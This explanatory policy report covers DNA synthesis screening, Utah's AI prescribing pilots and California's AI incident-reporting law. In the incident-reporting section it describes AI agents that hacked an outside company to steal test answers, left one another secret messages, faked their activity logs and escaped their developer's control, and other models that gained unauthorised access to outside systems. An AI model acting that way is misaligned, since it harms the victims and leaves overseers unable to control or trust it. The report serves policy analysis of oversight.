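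Human review is the slow and expensive part of screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a dispute from 2009, when two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing human analysis with an automatic comparison against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. The automatic check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the suppliers withdrew the plan within months. Later that year, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

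A hypothetical example shows why review takes so much work. Suppose that one order in 100,000 is dangerous and that the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders. Reviewers will see about 1,000 harmless flagged orders for every dangerous order, so a flagged order has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

| Share of harmless orders wrongly flagged | Harmless flags per dangerous order, if 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous | If 1 order in 10 million is dangerous |
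|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |

The right-hand column may be closer to reality, since IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. A reviewer could spend a career on false alarms and might start approving them without much thought. Customer checks help reviewers focus. If 950 of the 1,000 flagged orders come from laboratories that have already shown they do this kind of work, reviewers can concentrate on the other 50.

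### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

Genes carry instructions for making proteins, and some proteins are toxic. Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known sequences, so it might miss a harmful protein that AI has redesigned. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science*. They used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, then ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that four commercial companies took part.

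The existing software did not reliably detect the redesigned sequences and let thousands through. The team then worked with the software's makers to update it and ran the test again. The updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

The 97% applies only to the designs that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. Because the designs existed only on a computer, nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would be harmful if made. IFP mentions laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function, which suggests that many of the missed designs would fail. But the study used design tools from around 2023, and an attacker can now use better ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, November 2026) warned that AI agents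 may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further updates.

Publishing all the data would have given attackers examples of designs that older software missed. The team therefore published its overall findings but withheld the sensitive data and code. Qualified researchers can request these through IBBIS, a non-profit that checks who is asking and why. This makes the results harder for outsiders to verify, as with the flaws that Anthropic kept private during Project Glasswing.

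A harder problem is recognising a dangerous protein that resembles nothing known. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considered this a significant future challenge. Some developers are building software that predicts what a protein does instead of only what it looks like. Google DeepMind has also built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological security. Suppliers could use such marks to identify orders that need a closer look, but only if the customer used a design tool that adds them.

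### How many suppliers screen, and how well

An older IFP report, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, puts the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, gives an expert estimate that suppliers still don't screen 20% of orders. These figures make coverage look better than it is, because an attacker can choose a supplier that never screens, even a small one that receives very few of the world's orders.

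Companies that screen orders may not do it well. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work, for delivery to an office. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

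That test is three years old, and suppliers have since updated their software. A 2025 study had similar findings, but IFP notes that experts hotly debated its methods. IFP's writers also helped with one unpublished test and reviewed the evidence from two others, and they say all three showed inadequate screening across the industry. The testers kept the results private to avoid revealing which suppliers screen poorly. That is sensible, but it means the public has to rely on a summary by people who campaign for stricter rules.

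### The rules in late 2026

| | Main rule | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

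The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new system. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous and will test software and suppliers itself. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have good reason to police their own purchases.

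The policy doesn't cover privately funded researchers, who do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST may not receive the funding it needs to carry out its duties. Congress could fix both weaknesses with a law. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would make screening mandatory for every company selling to American customers. A House bill, introduced on 31 August, is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA suppliers have signed an open letter in favour of such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*,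 2026).

Publishing a list of approved suppliers may work against the policy's purpose. The government will publish one, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and researchers need it to know where they may buy. But IFP had warned five months earlier that naming the suppliers that screen would help an attacker avoid them. The list wouldn't fully reveal which suppliers don't screen, because a supplier missing from it might still do so. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would remove most of the problem.

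*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) points out that British guidance has no enforcement comparable to the American funding rule. Britain may become stricter. IFP says the government named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, and Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that Britain was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis. The EU's proposal is the broadest of the three because it would apply however the customer pays. It would also require member states to audit suppliers.

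### Suppliers outside the scheme

China has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country. It has no national screening rules, although large companies such as BGI have joined the consortium. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. One careless supplier anywhere may therefore seem enough to make everyone else's screening pointless.

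IFP replies that screening also deters people and helps the police find them. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police trace stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one.

Another rough, illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the police. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and each catches 90% of dangerous ones, which is close to what IFP hopes for by 2030. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If refusals have no consequences, the attacker can keep trying and will eventually succeed. If the police stop half of refused attackers before they try again, the overall chance of success is 44%, and if the police stop all of them, it is 28%. When only 20% of suppliers screen, the chance is at least 82% however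 good the police are. In IFP's own, more detailed model, patchy screening also achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers take part.

The comparison with car theft is imperfect. Police can tolerate some thefts as long as the total falls, but one successful attack with a pandemic virus could be catastrophic. Someone willing to cause a pandemic may also be harder to deter than a car thief.

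American rules can affect some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories there will have to meet American standards, and IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason. Companies that sell only to private customers outside the United States don't have this incentive.

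### Benchtop machines and split orders

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The American policy requires new machines sold to federally funded researchers to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. It does not cover machines that laboratories already own, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, worries that people could misuse these. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back but doesn't oblige them to. Benchtop synthesisers are still fairly few and most make only short pieces of DNA, so adding controls now would be much easier than refitting thousands of machines later. Even so, Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone who works on the problem full-time.

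A customer could also divide an order among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Short pieces contain less information, so it is harder to identify dangerous ones with software. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make whole genes. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted by 王, welcomes the American policy but criticises it for exempting the shortest pieces. Monrad and colleagues now accept that screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself, because scientists have become better at joining short pieces together.

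One response is to screen shorter pieces, which some software can already do with few false alarms. Another is a clearing house where suppliers compare orders and look for parts of the same sequence. This requires competitors to cooperate, and customers will want their trade secrets protected. Mistrust between the United States and China also makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers. Early work on a clearing house has begun, but none covers the whole industry.

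### What screening costs

Suppliers bear the expense of screening orders, but the benefit goes mostly to other people, and competitors that don't screen can charge less. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. Free software can compare sequences, so the main expense is checking customers. In a study cited by IFP, checking each customer cost $14.04 when a person did it and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210. If a new customer places one $70 order, the check would add 20% to the price when a person does it, but less than 2% with AI.

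Researchers could also prove their identity once and use the same credential with every supplier. This would save money on repeated checks, but anyone who stole a credential could use it everywhere.

The cost to society as a whole looks small. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely engineered pandemics are and how many of them screening would stop, and there is little evidence about either. A legal requirement would at least stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. But it could favour large companies that can easily afford to comply, which is one reason Mehta and Hopkins want NIST's standards to be clear and public.

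### How this differs from software security

DNA suppliers can adopt fixes faster than PHP's users did. Administrators all over the world had to install PHP's emergency fixes, and many were slow. The maker of a DNA screening tool can update it in one place, and every supplier that uses the tool can apply the update to its next order. The laboratories that buy DNA don't have to install anything. Attackers also have less freedom to experiment. A hacker can try millions of inputs on a private copy of a program, but someone who wants to know how a supplier will react has to place an order, which the supplier may report to the police.

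Failure has much worse consequences in biology than in software, however, which is why biology comes closer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, and borders will not keep it out of countries with good screening. Updating the screening software also does nothing about DNA that a supplier has already shipped. American policy requires suppliers to keep records for eight years, which could help by letting them check old orders against new lists of dangerous sequences.

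Screening is meant to prevent harmful use, and Gronvall wants more money for measures that defend against an outbreak or remedy its effects, such as vaccines and hospital preparations. These would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate, but they take a long time. Even in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies.

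## AI prescribing in Utah under staged human review

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe medicine safely under narrow limits and human checks. The earlier cases mostly concerned attackers, but the main danger here is an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong drug or missing a reason not to prescribe one. To guard against such mistakes, the state restricts what the AI may do and has doctors check its work, reducing the checks as evidence builds up.

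### The two pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults in Utah submit facial images and medical details through an app, and the system selects from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

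Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Under an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office can then extend the waiver twice. It cannot waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal permission before the pilot began.

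An earlier pilot covers renewals. The company Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and its AI began handling requests in January 2026. The AI can renew a prescription a clinician has already written, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's plan.

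| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosing mild to moderate acne and prescribing for it | Renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Permitted drugs | A few acne treatments applied to the skin | 192 common medicines, later 190 |
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs |
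| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's but needs fewer approved cases before it can act alone. The main justification is that its drugs are milder. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and a mistake with one could cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

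The figures for Nolla come from press reports, but the Utah Department of Commerce describes stricter rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors. In the last stage, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the state applies these rules to Nolla, 100 patients may not be enough to complete the first stage.

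### What each safeguard changes

The list of permitted drugs limits how much harm any single mistake can do. Nolla's AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, however badly it misjudges a case. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, also block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These rules depend on accurate information, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant.

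The list also protects against deliberate misuse. Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. That conclusion doesn't cover people trying to obtain drugs, but they have less to gain from fooling the AI because neither pilot allows controlled substances such as opioids.

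Having a doctor approve each prescription before it goes out is the strongest check, because the doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. But it takes a doctor's time for every patient, which the pilots are supposed to save. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards gets medicine to patients sooner, but a patient may already have taken the wrong drug by the time a doctor notices. A day's delay in catching a mistake matters little for an acne cream but could matter a great deal for a heart drug.

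Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions saves the most time but also misses the most errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them wrong, and a doctor checks a random 10%. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 59%. Sampling can show that a system has become much worse, but it usually won't find the individual patients who need help.

Someone also has to be responsible for the mistakes that get through. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and companies must have insurance that covers AI errors or set aside their own money to cover them. Liability gives a company a financial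 reason to be careful, provided it could pay a large claim.

In the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Nolla's later agreement partly addresses this criticism by banning disclaimers.

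Finally, the state can end either pilot at any time and for any reason. It also has a less drastic option after a severe adverse event: the AI stops acting alone, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. Companies must report such an event within 24 hours, separately from the statutory reporting duties that the next section covers.

### What a run of clean cases can prove

Suppose that the AI makes a mistake in a share *p* of cases, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance equal to 5%:

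(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean cases, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would produce 100 clean cases in a row less than 5% of the time. After 500 clean cases, the limit is 0.6%.

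This assumes that the reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*).

| Cases in which reviewers found no error | Upper limit if they catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first stage) | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |
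| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1.2% |

Utah's 95% threshold is also much looser than requiring no disagreements. At the same confidence level, a system that agrees with doctors in 95 of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. The state does require a perfect record on hard stops, so the rule of three applies there, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop count toward the sample. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the system catches all ten, its true failure rate on hard stops could still be as high as about 26%.

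Samples this small are unlikely to reveal rare harms. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a serious injury, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have one. It would take about 30,000 cases without a serious injury to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Mistakes may also cluster, which breaks the assumption that cases are independent. An AI that judges acne from photographs might do well on light skin and badly on dark skin, and 100 cases without a mistake would be little evidence against this if few of the patients had dark skin. Doctronic's original plan had a similar weakness, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. It also removed the sedative butalbital from the list, along with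 flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a dangerous one.

Clean cases are evidence only about the system and the patients that the doctors checked. Later patients may be older or sicker than the people who first try a new app. Doctronic also plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the version that eventually works alone may differ from the one that doctors approved. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

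### Whether doctors catch the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A doctor who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions may look less carefully at the next one. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in AI advice and counting how often people notice them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

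In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A good AI model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this drop.

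Training does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half got advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning. The others got advice with no planted errors and scored about 85%.

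These experiments are an imperfect guide to Utah. A reviewer there approves or rejects a prescription from a short list, which is easier than diagnosing breathing failure. But the planted errors in the experiments were frequent, and people may find it harder to stay alert when almost every case is fine. So the right-hand columns of the table above are realistic enough to worry about.

A second doctor helps if the two work separately. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three quarters, and the limit after 100 clean cases falls from 6% to 4%. The benefit is smaller if both see the AI's answer first and are misled in the same way. Utah could reduce this risk by having one doctor decide before seeing the recommendation. It could also directly measure how many errors the reviewers catch by adding a few test cases with known errors, as the experimenters did.

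### What the renewal pilot has found

The published results cover the first five months of the older Doctronic pilot, when a doctor still approved every renewal. The state reported percentages, which are easier to follow as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the doctor concluded | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
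| Referred the case to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Referral was overcautious | 87 |

The 65 cases in the second row matter most because, if the AI had been working alone, those patients would have received their medicine without information that a doctor wanted first. Many would probably have come to no harm, since doctors also differ on when a test is necessary. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its reported disagreements as minor to moderate at worst.

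Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, below the 95% that the state now describes for pilots like Nolla's. The rate is also well below the 99.2% of cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care visits. The tasks were different, but the gap is a reason for some caution about Nolla's claim, made before its pilot began, of more than 96% agreement.

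The reviewers questioned roughly one in 11 recommendations and overruled almost a third of the referrals, so they were not approving everything automatically. But they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new side effect, the reviewer might have had no way to notice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

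### The dispute over doctors and access

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because a patient's dose may need to change or another drug may have made the medicine unsafe. Without one, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

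The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office, but the board still cannot stop a pilot. That power belongs to the office, whose official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, so it may be slow to end a project it helped to design.

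National bodies object mainly to the later stages. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 specialists in adult medicine, argues that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe. It wants independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems and whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others. Until those studies are done, it opposes renewals without a doctor's prior approval. Researchers at Emory University are particularly concerned about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

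Supporters reply that many people cannot easily see a doctor. All but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors. New patients in major American cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment, according to survey figures that Doctronic cites and Medical Economics (2026) reports. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting may be in more danger than someone whose AI renewal skips a laboratory test. Doctronic also says that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs could be more thorough than what many patients get now.

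Some doctors don't see much danger in the task. Lance Downing, who practises at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it was not "necessarily a risky or even impressive" use of AI. Both sides have something at stake, since the companies want customers and doctors' organisations represent people whose work the AI might take over.

The case for access is stronger for renewals than for acne, because going without a heart or diabetes drug is more dangerous than waiting for a skin cream, but it is still mostly untested. About three months into the renewal pilot, the state had anecdotes about help in several languages and at any hour, but no robust evidence of benefits. It planned to measure most benefits in later stages, after gathering more evidence on safety. To find out whether the AI helps, the state would have to compare patients who use it with similar patients who don't,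 and count missed doses and hospital visits as well as disagreements between the AI and its reviewers.

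## Duties to report AI incidents and software flaws

Nolla Health and Doctronic agreed to report severe adverse events to Utah in exchange for permission to run their pilots. Most AI companies have no such agreement with a government, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed related laws.

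### How a report is meant to reduce risk

Suppose that 30 companies use the same AI agent to manage their files, and that each has a 5% chance in any month of discovering that the agent has deleted its backups. Each company has only about a 12% chance of discovering this in two or more months of a year, so one that sees a single case may dismiss it as a fluke. An agency that receives a report of every case can expect 18 in the year and will soon recognise a pattern. It can then warn the other companies and press the developer to fix the fault. If the reports then stop, the fix probably worked.

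This still works when many cases go unreported. If companies report only a fifth of their cases, the agency has about an 88% chance of receiving at least two reports in the year. But it can no longer tell how common the problem is, and it may mistake a lack of reports for a successful fix.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

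- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.
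- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

So if someone stole a copy of the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not have to be reported.

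The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Members of the public can also report incidents, using the confidential portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

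The office has to review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law doesn't mention warning other developers, and it doesn't require a company to fix the cause or show that a fix worked.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this law for failing to report.

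The state can also learn about dangers and violations from employees. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

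These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that are legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for excluding other employees.

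### The hack that nobody had to report

The first serious test of these duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort the hack did not cause. The fourth requires three things at once:

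1. **Deception of the developer.** The models had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this.
2. **No test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

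In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the hack that strengthened the case for deception. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. A company could still argue that the third condition was not met.

The office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but these models escaped their developer's control and attacked an outsider. Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic mistake in the law. A company has to judge whether an incident reveals a catastrophic risk before reporting it, but officials need the report to help them make that judgment.

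The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose to give the outside investigators access, but it let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A mandatory report with follow-up questions could have covered both.

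California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since used other powers to get answers. In October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta had opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta sued the company in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents, but they are much slower than a 15-day report.

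### What the law has produced so far

California has not yet published figures on reports made under SB 53. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the reports, using anonymised and combined information. The attorney general has a similar duty for whistleblower reports. Because few companies train models large enough to be covered by the law, officials may have to keep the summaries vague to avoid revealing who reported what. The original reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

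Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have failed to report some. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The best-known allegation concerns a different part of the law, the requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

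Incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, also fell outside SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants it strengthened. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which became the basis for the lighter approach in SB 53.

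In November, Newsom's administration proposed widening incident reporting, requiring independent testing and letting the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. It also argues that the government should receive enough information about serious incidents, which SB 53 doesn't yet ensure.

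### Similar duties elsewhere

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives it | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents | A new state AI office | 72 hours | Enacted, due to start on 1 January 2027 |
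| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning | Reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 |

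AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third American state with such a law. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so a similar hack might not have to be reported in any of them.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. European officials might therefore hear about an American company's accident before American officials do. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the EU share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A separate duty in the AI Act covers makers of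 high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems.

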